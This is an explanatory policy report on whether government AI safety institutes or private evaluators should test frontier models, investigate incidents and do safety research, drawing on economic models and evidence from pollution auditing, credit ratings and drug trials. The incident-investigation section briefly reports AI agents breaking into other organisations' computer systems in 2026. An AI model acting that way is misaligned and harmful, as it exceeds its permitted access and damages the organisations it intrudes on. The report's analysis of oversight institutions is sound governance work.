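# Who should build national AI safety capacity: government institutes, private research organisations and their roles

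## What national AI safety capacity is and who supplies it

National AI safety capacity is a country's ability to test advanced AI models, research their risks, investigate incidents, advise its agencies and train the people who do this work. Governments have been building it since 2023. That November, around an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first state institutes for this purpose. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up something similar.

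Private work is slightly older. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that safety testing grew quickly in late 2022 and early 2023 among developers (companies that train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and a few non-profit research groups. So a government that wants this capacity can hire its own scientists, rely on people already doing the work outside government, or do both.

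Most of the work concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The joint declaration by governments at Bletchley uses the term in this sense, covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could do harm. Because the definition is relative, a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, and governments may learn very little about this year's models from a test that was informative last year.

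### Five tasks

Most people associate national AI safety capacity with testing frontier models. The most valuable form is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside team examines a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix problems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2026, for example, its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as the AI minister confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026).

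How much a test reveals depends on what access the developer gives the testers. With "black-box" access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. "White-box" access also lets them examine the model's internals. It also matters whether they get the model before or after the tuning that shapes its behaviour. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) calls these distinctions pivotal for how effective an evaluation can be. Developers frequently give the US federal testing centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These versions are useful because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion, not what the model could do for someone who got past it.

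Basic safety research seeks knowledge that stays useful as models change, such as why AI systems behave as they do and how people can keep control of them. AISI, for instance, has studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. This research overlaps with testing, since much of it aims to develop better tests.

Investigating incidents means finding out what happened after an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. This became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* records that the British government set aside £40 million that autumn for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping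 New AI Security Plans* describes a plan for AISI to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and a ministry on ways to contain incidents.

Advice to agencies and technical standards help others use technical findings in their decisions. NIST reports, for example, that the US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. Standards can help many users at once, because a shared test procedure saves each agency or company from developing its own.

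The last task is training staff. Governments compete for engineers with companies that pay far more, and a country with no frontier developer may have few people who have worked on a frontier model. In 2024 the British and American governments included staff exchanges in their AI safety partnership, and Variengien and Martinet suggest lending experts to countries that lack them.

These jobs have different requirements. Testers need access and a way to keep secrets, and researchers need time. Investigators need someone to report the incident and then answer questions about it. Advisers need to know what the agency has to decide. A body could easily be good at one job and poor at another, which is a reason to consider each job separately before asking who should run them all.

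### Who does the work

A government institute is a state body with technical staff that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without the power to regulate it. The UK's AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. Japan placed its institute in an agency under the economy ministry.

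Government institutes have little legal power. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that, in mid-2026, no statute set out CAISI's duties and no agency or developer was legally obliged to act on its findings. But being part of the state can give these institutes access to sensitive work. Variengien and Martinet point out that some national security tests may be open only to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information, and the American agreements with developers provide for testing in classified environments.

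Private evaluators are non-profits or companies outside government that test AI models or examine a developer's safety practices. METR, an American non-profit, is among the best known. Faculty is a British company that does similar work. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company Scale published a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Sources classify Apollo Research differently. Araujo and colleagues grouped it with METR among the non-profits in 2024, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri list it with Faculty among the firms in 2026, so claims about "non-profit evaluators" as a class need rechecking each year. Private evaluators also differ in how closely they work with a developer.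 The closest is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee.

Safety think tanks research AI risk and policy and publish advice, but testing models is not their main work. British examples include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up. Part of a think tank's role is to criticise government plans in public, which a civil servant at AISI could hardly do. In October 2026, the AI minister had just announced new protections against AI threats when Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on UK policy, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that incident reporting was still only under consideration and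 might cover only the victims.

Some bodies fall between these groups. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity funded largely by public money, and in 2024 it led the British hub for AI standards, a job that AISI had left to it. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, as its national AI safety institute. Such bodies are hard to classify as public or private because their funding, their legal form and the person who sets their agenda can each be either.

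### The first institutes as of 2024

The standard description of the government institutes is still the one Araujo and colleagues published in October 2024. They looked at seven jurisdictions and identified the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with enough in common to define a type. Such an institute is a government body with technical specialists at its core. It focuses on the safety of advanced AI, leaves the rest of AI policy to others, and has no regulatory power.

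This last feature rules out the European Union's AI Office, which tests models but also enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a Centre for Future Generations brief from the same year, concluded that the office was not a safety institute, partly because a body that enforces rules may find it hard to win the trust of the companies it examines. Araujo and colleagues mostly agree that institutes do better without enforcement powers, which bring bureaucracy and political fights. But they acknowledge that the rules might be technically sounder if one agency had both the experts and the powers.

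They give the institutes three functions, all of which involve evaluating models. The first is research, to build the science of AI safety. The second is standards, meaning guidelines and protocols intended to influence what companies and governments do. The third is cooperation between governments, companies and researchers, at home and abroad. These functions describe what the founders intended at least as much as what anyone had done. At this point only the British institute had published significant work on evaluations, the American entry consisted largely of plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

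Araujo and colleagues also record three criticisms.

One criticism is that the institutes specialise too much. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that developers can game safety tests, that the tests cover bias and fairness badly, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a welfare office. Other critics, mainly in the United States, complained that a focus on safety holds back innovation. Araujo and colleagues answer that an institute could publish its order of priorities and the reasons for it. That would make the choice visible, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the choice is wrong.

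Another objection to national capacity is that it would be redundant. International bodies already write technical standards, and a dozen national institutes running the same general tests would soon learn little from each other. Supporters reply that countries can specialise, and that some overlap is useful as a second line of defence.

The remaining criticism concerns closeness to industry, and it seems the most serious of the three for the choice between public and private bodies. The danger is capture, in which a body serves those it examines or those who fund it instead of the public. Araujo and colleagues think that government status lowers this risk and has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refuse may face tougher measures later. They recommend transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies. But an institute without regulatory powers depends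 on developers' goodwill for access to their next model, and this dependence can itself lead to capture by giving the institute a reason to be lenient.

The claim about access has not always held since then. In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI's status as a government body did not protect its access when the US government, which has the developers on its soil, intervened.

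As in the 2024 description, AISI and CAISSI are technical government bodies without regulatory power, but the phrase "focused on safety" now needs qualifying. AISI has "security" in its name, though it still studies whether AI systems behave as intended and how people could control them if they did not. The American centre has changed more. When the Commerce Department first renamed it in 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less unchanged. Its current task list keeps the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and adds assessments of foreign competitors' systems and a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That duty is far from what Araujo and colleagues meant by cooperation. NIST's consortium of outside partners dropped "safety" from its name in 2026 and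 took up innovation and adoption as goals, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

The 2024 scheme also has a gap, since none of its three functions covers investigating incidents. The international network of institutes did plan to monitor incidents, but at the time no AI agent had broken into a company's systems. The British government has since assigned investigations to a new unit.

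### What a mandate settles

A research mandate is the document that sets out which questions a body must answer, for whom, and with what powers and money. CAISSI's task list covers much of this. It names the risks to study and the departments to work with, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It gives the centre voluntary agreements as its means of access and makes it industry's main point of contact in the government, but it sets no budget. AISI started with a much looser mission, to keep rapid advances in AI from surprising the country and humanity. A mission that broad lets good scientists pursue what looks important to them, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to say that they have strayed from it.

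Researchers in both public and private bodies do drift from public-sector problems to detached agendas. A public-sector problem is a question that a ministry, regulator or public service must decide and needs evidence on, such as whether a federal agency should buy a particular AI system. A detached agenda is a research programme on questions that public bodies don't need answered. The research may be excellent, and some of it may matter ten years later, but it doesn't help officials with the decisions they have to make now.

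Two empirical questions remain: which kind of organisation does each of the five tasks best, and what keeps the work tied to public-sector problems, whoever employs the people doing it?

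## What economic theory says about public and private provision

Economists have long studied when a government should do a job with its own staff and when it should pay someone else. If a contract could cover every eventuality, the choice would hardly matter, because a civil servant and a contractor could agree to the same duties. The choice is harder when contracts leave out something important. Three models of such cases bear on AI safety work, but none was designed with AI in mind, so applying them takes some judgement about which assumptions carry over.

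### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, imagine a manager who runs a service for the government. Their main case is a prison. The contract describes a basic service at a fixed price. Beyond that, the manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the running cost, C, are then:

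B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the starting levels, c(e) is the saving from cost cutting, and b(e) is the quality lost as a result. β(i) is the gain from improvements, minus what they cost to run. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract can't reward or forbid it.

In this model, public and private provision differ in who can approve a change that the contract doesn't mention. A private contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without the government's approval. To get paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change, so gets at most half the net gain from either. The employee may get less than half because the government can hire a replacement and keep using part of the idea. The share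 of the gain that depends on keeping the original employee is called λ, and it equals 1 if nobody else could carry out the idea.

Everyone works until one more unit of effort, which costs 1, brings in exactly 1. Writing a prime for the extra gain from the last unit of effort gives these conditions:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
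| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

In the model, a private contractor cuts costs too far because it counts the savings but ignores the damage to quality. It also invests less in improving quality than would be best for society, but more than a government employee would, unless the employee is irreplaceable. Costs are therefore always lower under private provision, while quality could be higher or lower.

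Private provision is clearly better when cost cutting does little damage, as in garbage collection. Public provision is better when the damage roughly cancels the savings, as long as improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason to make them. Hart and colleagues think prisons probably fit the second case, though they admit the evidence is thin. Tennessee, for example, counted 214 injuries in a private prison over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 in two public ones. The state's evaluators played down the difference because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

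Safety testing also has this contracting problem. A government can require an evaluator to check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it can't easily specify how hard the testers should try. An evaluator that replaces a month of expert probing with a standard set of questions can hand in a report that covers every required item. American prison accreditation had the same weakness. Its 463 standards typically required a prison to have a written policy on some subject without specifying what the policy should contain.

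Innovation matters more in testing than in prisons, because tests go out of date as AI models improve. When cost cutting does serious damage and innovation is valuable, it is unclear from Hart and colleagues' model whether public or private provision is better. They face the same problem with schools, and conjecture that competition makes private provision the better choice there, since parents can leave a bad school. Shleifer goes further in *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998), arguing that governments can meet many social goals through contracts and regulation, without public ownership.

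Whether competition would help in AI testing depends on who picks the evaluator. Hart and colleagues reject the idea of letting convicts choose their own prison, because prisons would then compete by tolerating gangs, drugs and perhaps easy escapes. A developer that picks its own evaluator has a similar reason to prefer a lenient one. If a public body picks the evaluator, competition might work roughly as it does for schools, but only if that body can tell a good test from a bad one.

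The model's implications are firmer for some of the other tasks. Investigating incidents resembles Hart and colleagues' example of foreign policy, where nobody can describe the work in advance. The government would have to renegotiate the contract whenever the evidence pointed somewhere new, and the contractor could charge heavily for agreeing, which favours doing investigations in-house. Running a fixed benchmark is more like buying weapons, where the buyer can set performance requirements and private suppliers have stronger reasons to innovate. Private suppliers can also handle training if agencies can compare courses. Basic research probably suits private provision too, because its purpose is to produce new ideas, though this relies on other scientists catching shoddy work. For advice, the choice depends on whether the buyer can judge its quality, which is a problem in itself.

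### Who should own a public good

Hart and colleagues assume that a contractor cares only about money. Many people who work on AI safety outside government care about the results of their work, which changes the analysis, particularly for research.

Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good. One country's use of it leaves just as much for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) argues that markets may supply too little of it, since a company bears the cost of safety measures while much of the benefit goes elsewhere. Companies and countries can each wait for someone else to pay. Some safety work, such as a confidential test report, is closer to a "club good", which many can use but the holder can withhold. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which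 is a reason not to give all of it away.

This explains why safety research needs funding from outside the market, but not who should run it. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, address that question using the example of a school. The government can improve the school at a cost of 2 and values the improvement at 1. An educational non-profit values it at 5 but can't do the work itself. The improvement is worth making because its combined value of 6 exceeds its cost. But no contract can specify it in advance, so the two sides bargain over payment only after the government has spent the money.

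If the government owns the school, it will finish the job whether or not the non-profit pays, because finishing is worth 1 to it and stopping is worth nothing. The non-profit therefore gets its benefit of 5 without paying. The government foresees that it would spend 2 to gain 1, so it never starts. If the non-profit owns the school, neither side gets anything without the other's cooperation, so they split the total value of 6 equally. The government would then gain 3 − 2 = 1, so it does the work.

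In general, let G and N be the values that the government and the non-profit place on each unit of benefit. Let b be the benefit if they cooperate, D the benefit if they fall out and the owner carries on alone, and y the government's investment. The government's payoff is:

½[(G + N)b + (G − N)D] − y

In the school example, b is 1, and D is 1 if the government owns the school and 0 if the non-profit does, which gives payoffs of −1 and 1. When the non-profit values the school more than the government does (N > G), a larger D weakens the government's bargaining position. The government therefore invests more if the non-profit owns the school, because the government's effort then adds little to D, and the non-profit invests more too. So the party that values the good more should own it, even if the other party provides all the money or skill.

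This result supports public funding of independent non-profits for basic safety research, provided that they value the research more than the government does. They might, since much of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations, who can't vote in the country's elections. But the result can fail when the two sides want different versions of the project, as with religious and secular schooling. The owner shapes the project to suit itself, so the other side has less reason to contribute. A ministry worried about AI-assisted fraud and a non-profit worried about humans losing control of AI could easily disagree in this way, even though both say they value AI safety.

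Besley and Ghatak also apply the result within government. A local authority that cares most about a local service should own it, even if the central government provides most of the resources. By the same reasoning, a ministry that needs advice on a public-sector problem should own the project, even if AISI supplies the scientists. The state would probably own incident investigation, because its citizens bear the harm. Training is different because most of the benefit goes to the trainee's employer. When the benefits are mostly private, the party that invests should be the owner, so agencies should run their own training.

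Whether the government should do the testing itself depends on what kind of private evaluator is available. A for-profit company that places no value on public safety should own the work only if its contribution matters much more than the government's. A non-profit that cares about the quality of its tests has less reason to cut corners, which weakens Hart and colleagues' case for public provision. If two bodies' efforts are perfect substitutes, only the one that values the good more will invest, so a government institute that repeats a non-profit's tests may drive the non-profit out of that work.

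### Freedom and direction in research

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares universities, where scientists choose what to work on, with firms, where the owner chooses.

Suppose a project needs one more successful step and is then worth V. A scientist who takes the practical approach succeeds with probability p. Left alone, scientists prefer the practical approach with probability α, and otherwise spend their time on something that doesn't advance the project. They could earn R in another job, and having to do the work they like less is as bad for them as losing z in pay. The expected payoffs are:

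Free scientist: αpV − R

Directed scientist: pV − [R + (1 − α)z]

The firm gets more focused work but must pay extra for it. Comparing the two lines shows that direction is better exactly when pV is greater than z.

When many steps remain, finishing the next one is worth much less than the final prize, V, because any later step could fail. That value rises as the project advances, so scientists should be free to choose their work in the early stages and be directed later. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, a project has eight steps and a final prize of 100, and each scientist has a one-in-ten chance of solving a step. The best plan leaves scientists free for three steps and then moves the project to a firm. Its expected payoff is 2.08, and the project succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after the first step, the payoff falls to 0.06 and the success rate to 4.4%. The example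 exaggerates the gap by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing, so the ranking of the two plans is more reliable than the exact figures.

There is some evidence that scientists will accept lower pay for freedom. Scott Stern, cited by Aghion and colleagues, compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and estimated pay differences of roughly 20–30%. Government institutes can't match developers' salaries, but they could offer more freedom.

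A "university" in this model is any employer that can credibly promise not to interfere with its scientists' choices. A government institute could qualify if its rules protected those choices, but a non-profit on a contract with strict milestones would not. The model therefore sorts tasks by who sets the agenda, whatever the employer's legal form. Basic safety research suits scientists who choose their own work. Pre-deployment testing, incident investigation and advice suit scientists whose employer directs them, because a decision is near and the right answer is valuable now. The model offers little guidance on training.

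In the model, a scientist who is free to choose projects has a 1 − α chance of working on something other than the practical problem. That can be acceptable early in a research programme, and in an extension of the model such detours sometimes start new lines of research. Modest rewards, such as prizes, can draw in scientists who only mildly dislike the practical work. But if a ministry needs everyone on its problem, directing them costs less than paying bonuses large enough to persuade them all.

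### When an evaluator stays silent

Suppose that a private evaluator has found a serious flaw in a model, and that the developer pays its fees. The contract allows it to publish. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- If the evaluator publishes, the developer hires someone else next time, which costs the evaluator F = £3 million in future profit.
- If it hides the finding and the truth comes out, it loses clients who wanted an honest evaluator, which costs it L = £12 million.
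- The truth comes out with probability q.

Hiding the finding costs qL on average, so an evaluator that cares only about money hides it when qL is less than F, which here means when q, the chance of exposure, is below 25%. If q is 10%, hiding the finding costs £1.2 million on average and publishing it costs £3 million, so the evaluator hides it. If q is 40%, hiding it costs £4.8 million on average, so the evaluator publishes.

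This calculation leaves out the harm to the public. The threshold would be 25% whether the flaw did £10 million of damage or £10 billion. The contractor in Hart and colleagues' model also ignores harm to the public when cutting costs.

If other developers would also stop hiring the evaluator, F might double to £6 million and the threshold would rise to 50%. Caring about the public lowers the threshold, to about 8% if a non-profit's staff would find silence as painful as losing £2 million. An evaluator that refuses fees still has an F above zero, because it can lose access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They typically work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see, which probably lowers q too. One remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying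 their own examiners, which researchers have tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Suppose a government institute makes the same discovery, and its director answers to a minister. The institute earns no fees, but it wants to test the developer's next model, and losing that access would be as bad as losing £1 million. L is still £12 million, for the funding and trust the institute would lose if a cover-up came to light. If the minister has no interest in protecting the developer, the institute stays silent only when q is below about 8%.

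But if the minister has just announced a large investment by the developer, and would cut the institute's budget by £4 million for undermining it, F is £5 million and the threshold is about 42%. The institute is then less candid than the private evaluator. Secrecy can keep even the institute with the disinterested minister quiet, if a classified finding has only a 5% chance of becoming public.

An institute's public status helps to the extent that the minister doesn't need the developer. Hart and colleagues observe that a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, whereas with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract. A minister could use the same power to remove an honest director. Fixed terms or a legal duty to publish would make it less risky for directors to be candid.

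### Buying advice without experts

A government that buys all its advice still has to judge the quality of that advice. Hart and colleagues discuss this problem in health care, where patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on treatment and so don't leave when it does. Competition therefore does much less good than it does among schools, which strengthens the case for some government ownership. A ministry with no AI experts has the same problem as the patients. If two firms bid to assess a model and the ministry can't tell thorough work from superficial work, it will tend to pick the cheaper bid, which may well be the superficial one.

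Aghion and colleagues reach a related conclusion in an extension of their model, where the head of a firm has to spend effort to find out which approach is practical. Without that knowledge, the head still has formal authority but can't use it, so the scientists do what they like. A ministry in this position could write a very strict research contract and still get research on whatever the contractor's staff found interesting.

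The buyer also needs to be able to see the contractor's work and be willing to enforce the contract. Hart and colleagues describe an immigration detention centre in New Jersey run by a company, Esmor, for the US government. The contract specified what kinds of guards to hire, but its terms still allowed Esmor to employ former warehouse guards. Esmor also gave them less training than the contract required. Government officers worked on the premises, but Esmor told its guards not to share information with them, and the government did less than it could have to enforce the contract. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

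A government could hire a second firm to check the first, which might help if the two were independent. But in AI, both firms would probably want work from the same few developers, and someone in the ministry would still have to decide between them when they disagreed. Licensing private regulators has the same problem, because officials have to judge the regulators.

None of this requires the state to do all the work itself. A prison contract in Nashville, for instance, required three government employees to be permanently on site, one of them to monitor the contract. AI may need far more public staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which draws on nine audit regimes, recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need more than black-box access, and leave other work to a private market under public oversight. It estimates that a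 large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees. One reason it gives is the high cost of verifying developers' safety claims, which suggests that a few contract managers wouldn't be enough.

### What the models leave out

Aghion and colleagues assume an infinite pool of scientists. In AI safety the pool is small, and a new government institute may fill its posts by hiring from private evaluators. Each job might then have the right employer according to the theory, while the country has no more people able to do the work than before.

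The economic theory also leaves out secrecy, which may restrict some national security tests to government bodies whatever their incentives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open problem how developers can run sensitive evaluations without leaking classified data. It suggests guarantees that developers will delete the data, or tests on government hardware in secure facilities. Secret results also do little for an evaluator's reputation, which keeps a private evaluator honest in the silence example.

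The theory's most serious omission is that a public tester may not control what it tests. Hart and colleagues let the owner of the prison decide how to run it, and their results depend on that. In AI testing, everyone needs access to the model, which belongs to the developer whoever does the testing. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. A government institute that relies on voluntary access therefore has much less control than a public owner has in the theory.

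## Experiments and statistics from other industries

Nobody has randomly assigned AI models to public and private testers and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from industries where researchers could check an examiner's report against an independent measurement, or against a report by an examiner paid by someone else. The best study concerns factory pollution in Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

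In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the pipes and chimneys. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for a false report. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), while factories reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

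Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to change this market. The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

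- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the technicians would visit.
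- In 2010, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the re-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, so a perfect match scored zero. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They then averaged the results for water and air pollutants separately and took the mean of the two averages.

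Late in 2010 the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it, and the last two rows are approximate because they are sums of the study's regression estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
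| Dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limits, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limits, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut that by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits at a plant under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

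About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and most of the fall was in water pollution. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, since the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator punished extreme readings more severely. For readings more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's power, against less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

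The sample was too small to test the four parts of the new rules separately, so the experiment can't distinguish the effects of random assignment, the central fund with its higher fee, the re-checks and the accuracy bonus. There is some weaker evidence on the bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at once, so something else that changed then could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that a recent re-check at one plant made auditors more accurate at the plants they audited under the old rules.

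Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket the higher fee. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors could still attract clients by being known as lenient, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. In terms of the earlier silent evaluator example, random assignment reduces the profit an auditor loses by reporting bad news, and re-checks raise the chance of being caught hiding it. The experiment isn't evidence that a government could succeed by copying only the central fund.

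The researchers estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the re-checkers began colluding with auditors. J-PAL, the research network that took part in the study, reports in its notice *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that Gujarat thought the results good enough to act on.

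### More visits by government inspectors

The Gujarat regulator also has its own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and the same two colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. They found that compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting, because the random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors choose, they concentrate on the plants they expect to be dirtiest, which may get ten visits a year, while half of all plants get fewer than one. A lack of penalties is probably not the reason, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten plants in the audit study's sample in the year before that study.

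The researchers estimated the value of the inspectors' discretion using a model in which the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. In simulations, visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The regulator had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The threefold figure depends on the model, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits achieved little.

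IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a page from one of the project's funders, gives a full title that describes the project as an evaluation of public and private sector approaches. The two experiments don't show that private auditors do better than public inspectors, because neither assigned plants to one kind of examiner instead of the other. The audit experiment changed the terms on which private firms worked, while the inspection experiment added public visits without using what the inspectors knew.

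The inspection result is a reason for a government AI institute to let experienced staff decide which models and dangers deserve the most attention, instead of requiring the same tests for everything. It also suggests that public and private examiners could help each other, since inspectors could use honest reports from private auditors to decide where to look.

### Who pays for bond ratings and drug studies

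Neither Gujarat experiment isolates the effect of who pays. The history of bond ratings comes closer, though it involved no random assignment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these judgements, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used that four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The increase appeared only for bonds with high expected fees or weak credit, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. A general change in S&P's methods wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

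Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Part of its evidence is that lower-rated mortgage-backed securities from the 2008–2009 financial crisis defaulted more often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order, which would be true even if every rating had been two grades too high.

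Comparing ratings with defaults among similar firms is a better test. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those firms' bonds. Either the agencies had become lenient or the firms had learned how to present themselves. Both could happen in AI testing, where a few evaluators deal with the same few developers year after year.

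Rating agencies can have conflicts of interest even when investors pay them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they also gain from generous ratings. Changing who pays only helps if the new payer wants accurate assessments, and even a government ministry may not want them.

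Medicine has far more data on sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers research comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. It includes 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would have found the same.

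Part of this gap could be innocent, because a company may pay for trials mainly of products it has reason to expect will work. That wouldn't explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98, based on only six papers). Lundh and colleagues add that standard checks for bias in a study's methods don't account for the difference between sponsors. A ministry that vetted AI test reports with a checklist of good methods might therefore miss the same slant. It would do better to have someone compare the conclusions with the data.

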